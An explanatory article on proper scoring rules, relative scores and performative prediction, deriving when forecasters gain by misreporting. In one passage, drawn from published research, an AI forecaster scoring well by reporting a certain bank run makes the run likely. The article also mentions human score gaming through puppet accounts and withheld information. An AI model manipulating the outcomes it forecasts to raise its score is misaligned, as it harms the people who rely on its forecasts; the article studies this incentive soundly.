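# Influencing a scoring baseline versus influencing the forecast outcome

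## Proper scores, relative scores and the assumption that the forecaster changes nothing

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 1. A scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a score, which people use to pay, rank or train forecasters. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to 1950s meteorology. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open now use these scores to rank their members, and researchers use them to rank AI systems. They often adjust a forecaster's score by subtracting the score that a reference forecast, the baseline, earned on the same question. The baseline may be the average forecast of a crowd, or the price in a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens.

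A forecaster's report can affect the baseline she is compared with or the event she is forecasting, and these effects create different incentives even when the scoring formula is the same. Suppose a forecaster posts on a platform that counts her report in the crowd average and then compares her with that average. She changes the baseline but not the event. Her own score still rewards honesty, so any temptation to misreport comes from the chance to make the baseline worse. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the other effect, in which a forecaster publishes the probability of a bank run in a newspaper and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Her report changes the event, and her own score generally stops rewarding honesty, whatever one subtracts from it. The incentives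 differ because the ordinary theory of honest scoring assumes that the report does not affect the event, an assumption usually so harmless that few people state it.

### Scores that reward honesty

Write q for the forecaster's belief that the event will happen, p for the probability she reports, and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Her score is S(p, y), and higher is better. The rule S is strictly proper if, for every belief q, her expected score is highest at p = q and nowhere else. (If some other report can tie with the honest one, the rule is merely proper.)

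Plausible rules can fail this test. One such rule sets the forecaster's score equal to the probability she gave to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies this rule to the question of whether a fair die will show a six. A forecaster who reports the true 17% can expect a score of 0.72, while one who reports 5% can expect 0.80, so the rule encourages forecasters to report probabilities that are too extreme.

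The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does not have this defect. It is the squared error of the forecast, here with a minus sign so that higher is better:

S(p, y) = −(p − y)²

With probability q the event happens and she scores −(1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it does not, and she scores −p². Her expected score is therefore

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −p² + 2pq − q = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

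Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) prove the same identity with the opposite sign in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark for AI forecasters on prediction-market questions. The term (p − q)² is the amount by which misreporting worsens the forecaster's expected score, and it is zero only when p = q. The other term, q(1 − q), measures her own uncertainty about the event. It does not depend on p, so honest reporting cannot reduce it.

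The main alternative is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope of this in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive below q, zero at q and negative above it, so the log score is strictly proper too. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. A Brier score cannot fall below −1, whereas a forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity. With its sign reversed, the log score is the cross-entropy loss on which developers train large language models, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out.

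Sign conventions vary in this literature. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, most of the recent statistical literature treats them as penalties, so a good Brier score is a low one. The argument is the same under either convention.

### The assumption about the event

In a 1956 paper, John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of what it means for a score to be proper. In a letter about that paper, McCarthy (1981) described its subject as a client who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities the weatherman assigned and the weather that occurred. The client's first problem is to find a payment rule that makes the weatherman state the probabilities he believes.

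McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes this assumption, the fourth on his list, and adds that most later work on scoring rules also makes it, usually without stating it. The assumption does not need stating for weather forecasts, because a forecast of rain does not affect whether it rains.

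Concluding from the Brier identity that p = q is best requires varying p while holding q fixed. This is valid only if the event is exogenous to the forecaster's report, meaning that its probability is the same whatever she reports. If q changed with p, the term q(1 − q) would no longer be a constant that one may ignore, and "report your belief" would become ambiguous, because her belief would depend on her report. Researchers call forecasts that influence the outcome performative predictions.

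McCarthy's assumption is only that the forecaster does not influence the event. This was enough because his weatherman's pay depended only on the stated probabilities and the weather. If the payment also depends on a baseline, the forecaster might influence that too.

### Why people subtract a baseline

Call S(p, y) the absolute score. The relative score is the absolute score minus the score of a baseline forecast b on the same outcome:

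S(p, y) − S(b, y)

One reason to use a relative score is that questions differ in difficulty. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of −0.25 on an event that she considers a coin toss and about −0.01 on one that she considers 99% certain, so someone who answers only easy questions will look skilled. Gneiting and Raftery give the same warning about weather forecasts, where a score that is better for one location or season may be worse for another. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters, ran into the problem when its participants began to answer different sets of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes the remedy, which adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. For questions from prediction markets, the adjustment estimates difficulty from the market's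 Brier score, which brings the adjusted score close to a relative one.

A relative score also gives exactly zero to a forecaster who copies the baseline, whereas an absolute score can hide copying. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, discusses an example from the first ForecastBench results of 2024. The language-model forecaster that did best on the whole benchmark had the market price in its prompt, yet its mean squared error on the prediction-market questions was 0.109. The price alone scored 0.096, so the system would have done better by repeating it. Another model, weaker overall, did best on these questions, but its 0.096 only equalled the price. The overall leader's relative score was therefore −0.013, while the AIA system, which also saw the prices, had an error of 0.075 and a relative score of +0.021. Both systems' absolute scores look respectable,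 and without the baseline a reader could not tell that only the AIA system had improved on the price.

A relative score also has a neutral value, zero, which an absolute Brier score lacks. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that a member's relative score is 0 on any question she skips, so skipping carries no penalty.

### Why a fixed baseline is harmless

Subtracting a baseline's score from a strictly proper score leaves it strictly proper, provided that the forecaster's report changes neither the baseline b nor the probability of the event. Her expected relative score is her expected absolute score minus the baseline's expected score, which does not depend on her report p. The report that maximises her expected absolute score therefore also maximises her expected relative score, and for a strictly proper rule that report is q.

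The argument works for any strictly proper rule. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general result that adding a term to a score is "inconsequential" for the best report if the term depends only on the outcome. The forecaster need not know the baseline, which may be a price she has never seen or one that reflects better information than hers. The proof requires only that her report does not change the baseline.

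For the Brier score the uncertainty term q(1 − q) appears in both expectations and cancels, which leaves

(b − q)² − (p − q)².

This formula adjusts for difficulty, since the part of the score that reflects unpredictability has dropped out. The most an honest forecaster can expect to score is (b − q)², which depends on how far the baseline is from her own belief. She would therefore prefer a worse baseline, but as long as she can't influence b, this preference has no effect on what she reports.

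Some baselines are fixed, so forecasters cannot influence them. The Baseline score on Metaculus, for example, uses a rescaled log score to compare each forecast on a yes-or-no question with a constant 50%. For a forecaster who believes that an event has an 80% chance, the site lists an expected score of +24 for a report of 70%, +28 for 80%, +21 for 90% and −34 for 99%. The honest report of 80% therefore has the highest expected score.

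A constant baseline doesn't account for how difficult a question is. When everybody knows the answer is nearly certain, everybody beats 50% by a wide margin without showing any skill. A crowd forecast or a market price is a much better baseline because it reflects what other people already know, which is why platforms also compare forecasters with one another, as Metaculus does with its Peer score. But this kind of baseline is made up of people's reports and trades, which may include those of the forecaster being evaluated. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a crude way to exploit this. A forecaster opens many puppet accounts and uses them to enter bad forecasts on the questions she has answered herself. Her relative score improves even though her own forecasts are no better.

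### The running example

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q = 0.80, while the crowd without her puts it at c = 0.60. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also use these two numbers to illustrate their Alpha Score, a relative Brier score against a market price. If she reports 0.80 and the event happens, her absolute score is −0.04 and the crowd's is −0.16, so her relative score is +0.12. If it does not happen, her absolute score is −0.64 and the crowd's is −0.36, so her relative score is −0.28. Given her belief, her expected relative score is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.04, which equals (0.60 − 0.80)², as the formula gives.

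These are the expected Brier scores for several reports, assuming that nothing she reports changes the event, the crowd's 0.60 or the constant 50%.

| Report p | Absolute score | Relative to a crowd at 0.60 | Relative to a constant 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | −0.17 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | −0.16 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | −0.17 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

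The three columns of scores differ only by a constant, so the honest report of 0.80 scores best in each. Under the log score, the honest report's expected score relative to the crowd is about 0.09, and again no other report does better.

These are expected values, and the score on a single question is weak evidence of whether anyone has achieved them. The formula Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive for the variance of a relative Brier score, 4q(1 − q)(b − p)², gives a standard deviation of 0.16 here, four times the expected gain. A forecaster who maximises her expected score still has the incentive. One who wants to win a prize for first place may have other reasons to misreport, even against a constant baseline.

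It also matters that a relative score subtracts the baseline's score. Atmospheric scientists often use a skill score, which instead divides the forecaster's gain over the reference by the gain that a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. In the example, with a single question and the baseline at 0.60, the ratio is 1 − (p − y)²/(0.60 − y)². The denominator is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, so errors count for more when the event happens, and the forecaster should shade her report upwards. Her best report is 0.90, with an expected skill score of 0.50, against 0.44 for the honest 0.80. The division alone creates this distortion, since she has influenced nothing. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it fades as the score averages over more independent forecasts.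 Subtraction does not create the distortion, so if a forecaster with a relative score gains in expectation by misreporting, the cause must be something that her report influences.

In the example, c = 0.60 is defined as the crowd's forecast without her, so a platform that uses c as its baseline meets the condition of the proof. If the platform computes the average after she reports, its baseline is a different number, b, which depends on p.

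## What happens when a report moves only the baseline

When the crowd average includes the forecaster's own report p, the baseline becomes a function of that report, b(p), while the event still happens with probability q. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* treats the aggregate's score as a constant "outside the forecaster's control." This simplification matters little when she is one of hundreds. But if her report carries substantial weight, it changes the aggregate's score, and her best report is no longer her belief. The calculation below, which is not a published theorem, uses the Brier identity and elementary calculus to find how far her best report is from her belief.

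### The two terms of the relative score

The forecaster's own expected Brier score is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q), and the baseline's is −(b(p) − q)² − q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first gives her expected relative score:

−(p − q)² + (b(p) − q)²

The first term measures her own accuracy. It is highest at p = q, as it would be without a baseline, because her report does not affect the event. The second term adds the baseline's squared error, so she gains whenever the baseline moves further from what she believes.

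The first term peaks at the honest report q, so if she moves away from q by a small amount ε, she loses only ε². The same move shifts the baseline by about b′(q)ε, where b′ is the slope of the baseline in her report, and this changes the second term by about 2b′(q)(b(q) − q)ε. Because this change is proportional to ε, it outweighs the ε² loss when ε is small enough. A small misreport in the right direction therefore raises her expected score, unless the baseline does not respond to her report or already equals her belief.

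In the example from the previous section, the forecaster believes 0.80 and the crowd without her is at 0.60. If her report makes up a quarter of the average, an honest report puts the baseline at 0.65. If she reports 0.79 instead, she loses 0.0001 in accuracy, but the baseline falls to 0.6475. That raises the second term by about 0.00076, more than seven times the loss.

As she shades further, the cost grows faster than the benefit. Her best report is where the two balance, which is where the derivative of the expected relative score is zero:

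−2(p − q) + 2b′(p)(b(p) − q) = 0

p − q = b′(p)(b − q)

The distortion in her report equals her influence on the baseline multiplied by the baseline's error, both measured at the report she actually makes. If the baseline moves in the same direction as her report, she shades her report to the same side of q as the baseline. If other forecasters react against her and the baseline moves the opposite way, she exaggerates her disagreement.

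### A baseline that includes her report

The simplest baseline of this kind is a weighted average, b = (1 − w)c + wp, where c is the crowd's forecast without her and w is the weight of her report. Its slope b′ is w everywhere, and its error is

b − q = (1 − w)(c − q) + w(p − q).

Putting this into the condition p − q = w(b − q) and collecting the terms in p − q gives (1 − w²)(p − q) = w(1 − w)(c − q). For w below 1, dividing by 1 − w² leaves

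p* = q + w(c − q)/(1 + w).

Her best report is therefore a weighted average of her belief, with weight 1/(1 + w), and the crowd's forecast, with weight w/(1 + w). The resulting baseline is b* = q + (c − q)/(1 + w).

She harms the baseline by agreeing with it more, because moving her report towards the crowd's withholds part of the correction that an honest report would make. The average then stays further from what she believes. She could harm the baseline more by reporting something far below the crowd's 0.60, but her own accuracy would suffer more than the baseline's.

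At p* her expected relative score is (c − q)²(1 − w)/(1 + w). With an honest report the first term is zero and the baseline's error is (1 − w)(c − q), so she expects (1 − w)²(c − q)². Misreporting gains her the difference:

w²(1 − w)(c − q)²/(1 + w)

For small w, the gain is proportional to w², so it falls quickly as her weight shrinks. At w = 0.01 in the running example, her best report is 0.798 and the gain is about 0.000004.

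### The example with a weight of one quarter

With w = 0.25, the formula gives p* = 0.80 + 0.25 × (−0.20)/1.25 = 0.76. The table lists the two terms and their sum for several reports.

| Report p | Own accuracy, −(p − q)² | Baseline b | Baseline's squared error | Expected relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.0400 | 0.600 | 0.0400 | 0.0000 |
| 0.72 | −0.0064 | 0.630 | 0.0289 | 0.0225 |
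| 0.76 | −0.0016 | 0.640 | 0.0256 | 0.0240 |
| 0.80 | 0.0000 | 0.650 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 0.90 | −0.0100 | 0.675 | 0.0156 | 0.0056 |

Reporting 0.76 instead of 0.80 reduces her expected accuracy by 0.0016, but it also lowers the baseline from 0.65 to 0.64, which raises the second term by 0.0031. Her expected relative score rises from 0.0225 to 0.0240, a gain of about 7%. The crowd's forecast gets worse by the same 0.0031, roughly twice her gain. Any report between 0.72 and 0.80 has a higher expected relative score than an honest one, so she can gain from shading without knowing w or c exactly.

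Shading also makes her score less variable. If the event happens, the honest report scores 0.0825 and the shaded one 0.0720. If it does not, the honest report scores −0.2175 and the shaded one −0.1680. The standard deviation of a relative Brier score is proportional to the gap between report and baseline, according to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's variance formula. Shading narrows that gap from 0.15 to 0.12, which lowers the standard deviation from 0.120 to 0.096. A risk-averse forecaster therefore has a second reason to shade.

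She could act on this incentive at once if she worked it out, but she would find it hard to discover by trial and error. On a single question, the shaded report scores 0.0105 less than the honest one if the event happens and 0.0495 more if it does not. The standard deviation of that difference is 0.024, sixteen times the average gain of 0.0015. With the error rates that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use in their power analysis, she would need about 1,600 independent questions like this one to detect the gain. They plan about 350 predictions per agent in their own benchmark.

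### When the incentive disappears and when it explodes

The next table holds the belief at 0.80 and the outside crowd at 0.60 and varies only the weight.

| Weight w | Best report | Baseline at the best report | Score if honest | Score at the best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| 0.10 | 0.782 | 0.618 | 0.0324 | 0.0327 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.0225 | 0.0240 |
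| 0.50 | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.0100 | 0.0133 |
| 0.75 | 0.714 | 0.686 | 0.0025 | 0.0057 |
| 1 | any | equal to the report | 0 | 0 |

At w = 0 the baseline is exogenous and honesty is best. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) builds a score of this kind by subtracting the average score of all the other forecasters from each forecaster's own. Hudson explains that each forecaster can treat the others' predictions as constants and therefore faces a strictly proper rule. This relies on the others not revising their predictions after seeing hers. If they do, her report affects the baseline through them, and her effective weight is above zero even though the formula leaves her out. The benchmark that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe prevents such revisions among its participants by having them submit encrypted forecasts and reveal them only after the deadline. The baseline is the market price at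 that deadline, and the participants do not trade in the market as part of the benchmark.

The incentive also vanishes when c = q. An honest report then leaves the baseline exactly at her belief, and if w is below 1, any other report reduces her accuracy more than the baseline's.

Hiding the crowd's forecast, c, from her does not always remove her incentive to misreport. If she does not know c, the same calculation gives her best report as q + w(E[c] − q)/(1 + w), where E[c] is her expected value of c. For the Brier score, this holds even if she thinks the crowd knows something she doesn't. If she expects the crowd to agree with her on average, her best report is honest. But a forecaster with an unusual source may be fairly sure that the crowd's forecast is too low, and she will shade her report downwards without having seen it.

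At w = 1 the baseline equals her report. The two terms then cancel, so every report scores zero and the score gives her no reason to prefer one over another. As w approaches 1 from below, her best report approaches 0.70, halfway between her belief and the crowd, so shading under a weighted average never takes her past the midpoint.

If the weight w is above 1, the baseline moves further than her report does. An ordinary average cannot behave this way, but it could happen if other forecasters overreact to her. The squared term in her expected relative score then has a positive coefficient, w² − 1, so the curve opens upwards. The formula for p* therefore gives her worst report, and her best report lies at an extreme.

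Suppose w = 1.25, the baseline is capped at 0 and 1, and she believes the event is 80% likely. An honest report moves the baseline to 0.85 and earns an expected 0.0025. A report of 0.12 moves the baseline to 0. The squared distance from her belief is then 0.4624 for her report and 0.64 for the baseline, so she expects a relative score of about 0.18. A report of 0.12 is her best, because the others will make an even larger mistake by following her.

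If the baseline does not respond linearly to the report, the condition p − q = b′(p)(b − q) can hold at several reports, some of which may be minima. A report that satisfies it is a local maximum if b′(p)² + b″(p)(b − q) is less than 1, where b″ measures how fast the slope is changing. For a straight line, this requires w to be below 1. A small average influence therefore does not guarantee a small distortion. If other forecasters ignore modest disagreements but move sharply toward a large one, a large misreport may benefit the forecaster even though a small one has almost no effect on the others.

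### Why trusted forecasters earn less

An honest forecaster expects a relative score of (1 − w)²(c − q)². In the example, her expected score is 0.0400 if the baseline excludes her report, 0.0225 if her report has a quarter of the baseline's weight, and 0.0100 if it has half. Her belief and the accuracy of her forecast are the same in all three cases.

Her relative score falls by as much as her report reduces the crowd's squared error. With a quarter of the weight, her honest report reduces that error from 0.0400 to 0.0225, so her relative score falls by 0.0175. A platform that gives more weight to people with good records therefore rewards them less for the same information. If everyone adopts a forecaster's report completely, her relative score is zero, however much she knows.

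Shading recovers only 0.0015 of this 0.0175 loss, or about 9%. Even her best attainable score, (c − q)²(1 − w)/(1 + w), falls as w rises from 0 to 1, so she would prefer to have no influence on the baseline. The gain from shading, as a fraction of her honest score, is w²/(1 − w²), which is about 7% at a weight of one quarter, a third at one half and 129% at three quarters. The absolute gain is largest at a weight of about 0.62, where it is about 9% of (c − q)².

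These limits apply when the forecaster influences the baseline only through the number on which she is scored, because every distortion then reduces her accuracy. She may have other means that don't. Her best score is proportional to (c − q)², so she gains if the other forecasters stay far from her belief, and she can help keep them there by withholding what she knows or misleading them. The puppet accounts described in the previous section also work this way. The squared-error calculation doesn't limit this behaviour, since p can stay near q while c gets worse.

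*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* offers some evidence that forecasters respond to this incentive by keeping quiet. Among the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus at the time, nine left comments on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast, and one on only 0.7%. A top-ten forecaster said they had begun to comment less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that it was better not to share. The organisers of one AI forecasting tournament with a $50,000 prize resorted to requiring at least three comments from each participant. It is plausible that the incentive discourages comments, but the low comment rates are weak evidence of this, because writing comments takes time and people might skip them under any scoring rule.

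Deliberate deception is a smaller problem, according to the paper, at least while forecasting competitions remain small. Its examples come from PredictIt, a political betting market. In 2017 an outfit called Delphi Analytica published a poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The next day the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. A political scientist who investigated thought the main motive was probably trolling, with market gains secondary. The poll moved the price without anyone having to post an inaccurate forecast under their own name.

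### Other proper scores

The argument holds for any smooth, strictly proper score on a yes-or-no event, not only squared error. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster whose belief is p. Gneiting and Raftery show that G must be convex and that it determines the score. A forecaster who reports p receives G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the event happens and G(p) − pG′(p) if it does not. If she believes q, her expected score is therefore G(p) + G′(p)(q − p). The derivative of this with respect to p is G″(p)(q − p), because the two G′(p) terms cancel.

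The slope is thus the distance between belief and report multiplied by the curvature of G, which determines how heavily the score counts an error at that point on the scale. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) gives the same expression for losses, with the opposite sign. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) also separates the slope into a linear term and a weight function, and links the weight to the curvature of the honest forecaster's expected loss.

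The baseline's expected score has the slope G″(b)(q − b) in b, and b itself moves at the rate b′(p). Setting the slope of the relative score to zero gives the general condition:

p − q = b′(p) × [G″(b)/G″(p)] × (b − q)

For the Brier score, G″ equals 2 everywhere, so the ratio in the middle is 1 and the condition reduces to the earlier one. For the log score, G″(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), which is smallest at p = 0.5 and grows without bound as p approaches 0 or 1. The ratio is then p(1 − p)/(b(1 − b)).

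Metaculus has used relative log scores in tournaments. If a yes-or-no question resolves yes, the score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the forecast to the community median. A forecaster at 80% against a median of 40% would earn ln 2, or about 0.69.

In the running example with w = 0.25, solving the log-score condition numerically gives a best report of about 0.77 and a baseline of about 0.642. The expected relative score rises by about 4%, from 0.0542 to 0.0566. She shades a little less than under the Brier score because the log score weights her error near 0.77 more heavily than the baseline's error near 0.64.

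The log score does not always reduce the distortion. If the two numbers are swapped, so that the forecaster believes 0.60 and the outside crowd is at 0.80, the best report is 0.64 under the Brier score and about 0.65 under the log score. The baseline is now more extreme than the forecaster's belief, so the log score gives its error more weight. Changing the proper score can affect the size of the misreport but cannot eliminate it, because G″ is positive for the scores considered here. The right-hand side of the condition is therefore zero only when the baseline does not respond to the report or is already right.

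### Recovering the belief behind the report

Under the Brier score with a weight below 1, the misreport is predictable enough to undo. Rearranging the formula for p* gives

q = (1 + w)p* − wc.

A report of 0.76 with w = 0.25 and c = 0.60 becomes 1.25 × 0.76 − 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.80. An analyst who sees only the published average b can use q = (p* − wb)/(1 − w), which gives the same answer.

A platform could also do the shading for the forecaster. *Properization* (2018) describes a general way to do this, which turns an improper score into a proper one. The scorer takes the stated belief, finds the report that would have been best for someone who held it, and awards the score of that report. For a weighted average with w below 1, the resulting score is strictly proper, because different beliefs lead to different best reports. The method does not always achieve this, and one of the paper's examples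 is proper but not strictly proper.

The result in this case is simple. For any report and baseline, the relative Brier score on an outcome y is (b − y)² − (p − y)², which equals (b − p)(b + p − 2y). At the best report, b* + p* = c + q and b* − p* = (c − q)(1 − w)/(1 + w). Substituting these gives

[(1 − w)/(1 + w)] × [(c − y)² − (q − y)²].

The second bracket is the relative score the forecaster would earn by reporting honestly if the crowd average excluded her. A forecaster who shades optimally therefore receives a fixed fraction of that score whether or not the event happens. With w = 0.25 the fraction is 60%, so she earns 0.072 instead of 0.12 if the event happens and loses 0.168 instead of 0.28 if it does not. If a platform shaded reports automatically, her score would be the same, apart from this scaling, as if the platform had left her out of the average.

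Correcting for shading after the fact is risky because it works only if the forecaster did shade her report. The correction would turn an honest report of 0.80 into 0.85, a larger error than the 0.04 it was meant to remove. She may also have other reasons to misreport. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) considers forecasters who are rewarded when the outcome becomes known and care less about later rewards. If one outcome would become known sooner than the other, its score counts for more, which makes a strictly proper score improper. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.80 and gives the score in the "no" case 90% of the weight of the score in the "yes" case. Her best Brier report is then 0.80/(0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 0.82, whatever the crowd forecasts.

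Distortions of this second kind can be much larger than the shading in the running example. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* analyses a rule, then used by Good Judgment Open, that averages a forecaster's score over the life of each question. In its example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves as "no" after a year. The forecast for the first two weeks determines the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of the score if it doesn't. Someone who believes 10% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74%. An analyst who attributed that report to baseline influence and applied the correction for w = 0.25 would move it even further from the crowd. If the crowd were at 10%, the analyst would infer a belief of 90%.

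## What happens when a report moves the outcome

If the forecaster's report affects the event instead of the baseline, there is no single probability q, because the event may be more or less likely after a report of 0.60 than after a report of 0.90. We write f(p) for the probability she gives the event once she has reported p. We assume for now that she receives her absolute score, with no baseline subtracted.

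The term performative prediction comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, does something by being spoken. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, applies the term to both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts. Hudson credits the term to a 2020 machine-learning paper by Perdomo and colleagues. Armstrong and O'Rorke had raised a similar concern in 2017 about "oracle" AI systems, which make predictions but do not otherwise act.

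### Honesty as a fixed point

The forecaster's belief f(p) now depends on her report p, so the two agree only if f(p) = p. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a report a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty, because readers can rely on a fixed point when they make decisions. If p and f(p) may be far apart, readers learn little about the actual risk from a published 30%.

In their example of a newspaper forecast that can set off a bank run, the forecaster is an AI, and the probability of a run after it publishes p is

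f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these is a fixed point. The chance of a run is 10% if the newspaper publishes 10%, and 90% if it publishes 90%. The bank's customers would much prefer the first forecast, but both are honest, so honesty alone does not determine what the newspaper should print.

If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point, and if the absolute value of its slope also stays below some constant less than 1, it has exactly one. If f jumps, it may have none. Boeken and colleagues describe a stylised epidemic in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half. Distancing always prevents the wave of infections, which is otherwise certain. Any forecast above one half is therefore followed by few infections and any other forecast by many, so no forecast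 is correct. The best report under the Brier score is exactly 0.50, even though the wave is certain to come once that report is made.

### The forecaster's stake in the event

Replacing q with f(p) in the Brier identity gives an expected score of

−(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term still rewards accuracy. The second was constant when the report could not affect the event, but now the forecaster can improve it by pushing the event's probability towards 0 or 1, which makes the event more predictable. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who finds traffic on one road hard to predict. She falsely announces a terrible jam there, drivers switch to a more predictable road, and she earns a good score for forecasting traffic on that second road.

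The incentive also follows from what she earns in each outcome. In the running example, an honest report of 0.80 earns her 0.60 more if the event happens than if it doesn't. Every proper score creates this kind of gap, which is harmless as long as she can't affect the event. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a blog post that led to the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, compares her to a trader who already holds securities that pay out if the event happens. The trader may buy more at a small expected loss if doing so makes the event more likely, because the securities she already holds then rise in value.

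For the Brier score, the stake at a report p is 2p − 1. Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½).

The error in her report equals her influence on the event multiplied by the report's distance from one half. The corresponding condition for baseline influence was p − q = b′(p)(b − q), which has the baseline's error in place of the report's distance from one half.

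In the bank-run example, honest reports of 0.10 and 0.90 both have an expected Brier score of −0.09, and an honest 0.60 has −0.24. The score therefore gives the AI no reason to prefer the safe fixed point (0.10) to the disastrous one (0.90). But an AI that maximised its expected score would instead report p = 1, a forecast that a run is certain, because that report has the highest expected score of all, −0.054. The probability of a run would then be 0.946.

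The outcome the forecaster favours depends on details of the score that would not otherwise matter. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* constructs strictly proper scores that favour either outcome. One is equivalent to the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 if the event does not happen. When the report cannot affect the event, this bonus does not change the best report. In the bank-run example, it moves the best report from 1.00 to about 0.02, and that report makes the probability of a run about 0.08.

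### The running example without a baseline

To compare this incentive with the earlier one, suppose the event follows the report with an outcome slope a of 0.25, the same number as the baseline weight used before:

f(p) = 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25p = 0.60 + 0.25p.

The only fixed point is 0.80. The table shows what happens to the two terms of the Brier score as the report changes.

| Report p | Event's probability f(p) | Accuracy, −(p − f)² | Predictability, −f(1 − f) | Expected score |
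|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.7500 | −0.0225 | −0.1875 | −0.2100 |
| 0.80 | 0.8000 | 0.0000 | −0.1600 | −0.1600 |
| 0.90 | 0.8250 | −0.0056 | −0.1444 | −0.1500 |
| 0.95 | 0.8375 | −0.0127 | −0.1361 | −0.1488 |
| 1.00 | 0.8500 | −0.0225 | −0.1275 | −0.1500 |

Her best report is 0.95, which raises the event's probability to 0.8375. The error of 0.1125 is the slope times the report's distance from one half, 0.25 × 0.45. Misreporting improves her expected score by 0.01125, which is 7.5 times what she could gain by shading her report against a baseline in which she had a quarter of the weight. Every report above 0.80, including 1, has a better expected score than the honest one.

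For a linear f with fixed point q and a slope a between 0 and one half, the best report is

p* = q + a(q − ½)/(1 − 2a),

or the nearer end of the scale if this falls outside it. When p* lies within the scale, the gain from misreporting is a²(q − ½)²/(1 − 2a). Like the gain from baseline influence, it shrinks with the square of the slope. With a slope of 0.01 the forecaster would report 0.803 and gain about 0.000009. At larger slopes she reaches the end of the scale quickly. In the example her best report is already 1.00 when the slope is about 0.29.

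At that point, even a reader who knows the slope can't recover the event's actual probability from her report. With a slope of 0.5, every fixed point above one half leads to a report of 1.00, while the actual probability may be anything from 0.75 upwards.

If a higher report makes the event less likely, she understates the probability instead. Suppose f(p) = 1 − 0.25p, which also has its fixed point at 0.80. Her best report is 0.75, because reporting below the fixed point raises the event's probability, in this case to 0.8125. The event becomes more predictable in both cases, but the report becomes more extreme only in the first.

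She benefits only if she accounts for her influence when choosing the report. If she instead kept revising it to match the probability that her previous report had produced, she would move from 0.95 to 0.8375, then 0.809, then 0.802, and would settle at 0.80. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this procedure always reaches the fixed point when the absolute value of f's slope stays below some constant less than 1. Machine-learning researchers call such fixed points performatively stable. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats them as a sensible target for policymaking and for language-model systems whose deployment shapes the data used to retrain them.

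### How general the problem is

A different proper score would not solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper score and any p strictly between 0 and 1, there is some f whose only fixed point is p but for which a different report scores better than p.

The proof starts with a world in which the event's probability always equals the forecast, so f(p) = p. Every report is then honest, but a strictly proper score does not give them all the same expected score, and some other report p′ always scores higher than the chosen fixed point. If the event's probability is instead pulled very slightly from the forecast towards the fixed point, p′ is no longer honest, but it is still almost accurate, so its expected score barely changes and remains higher than the fixed point's. With a fixed point of 0.80 and a slope of 0.95, for example, a report of 1.00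 makes the event 99% likely and has an expected Brier score of −0.01, against −0.16 for the honest report.

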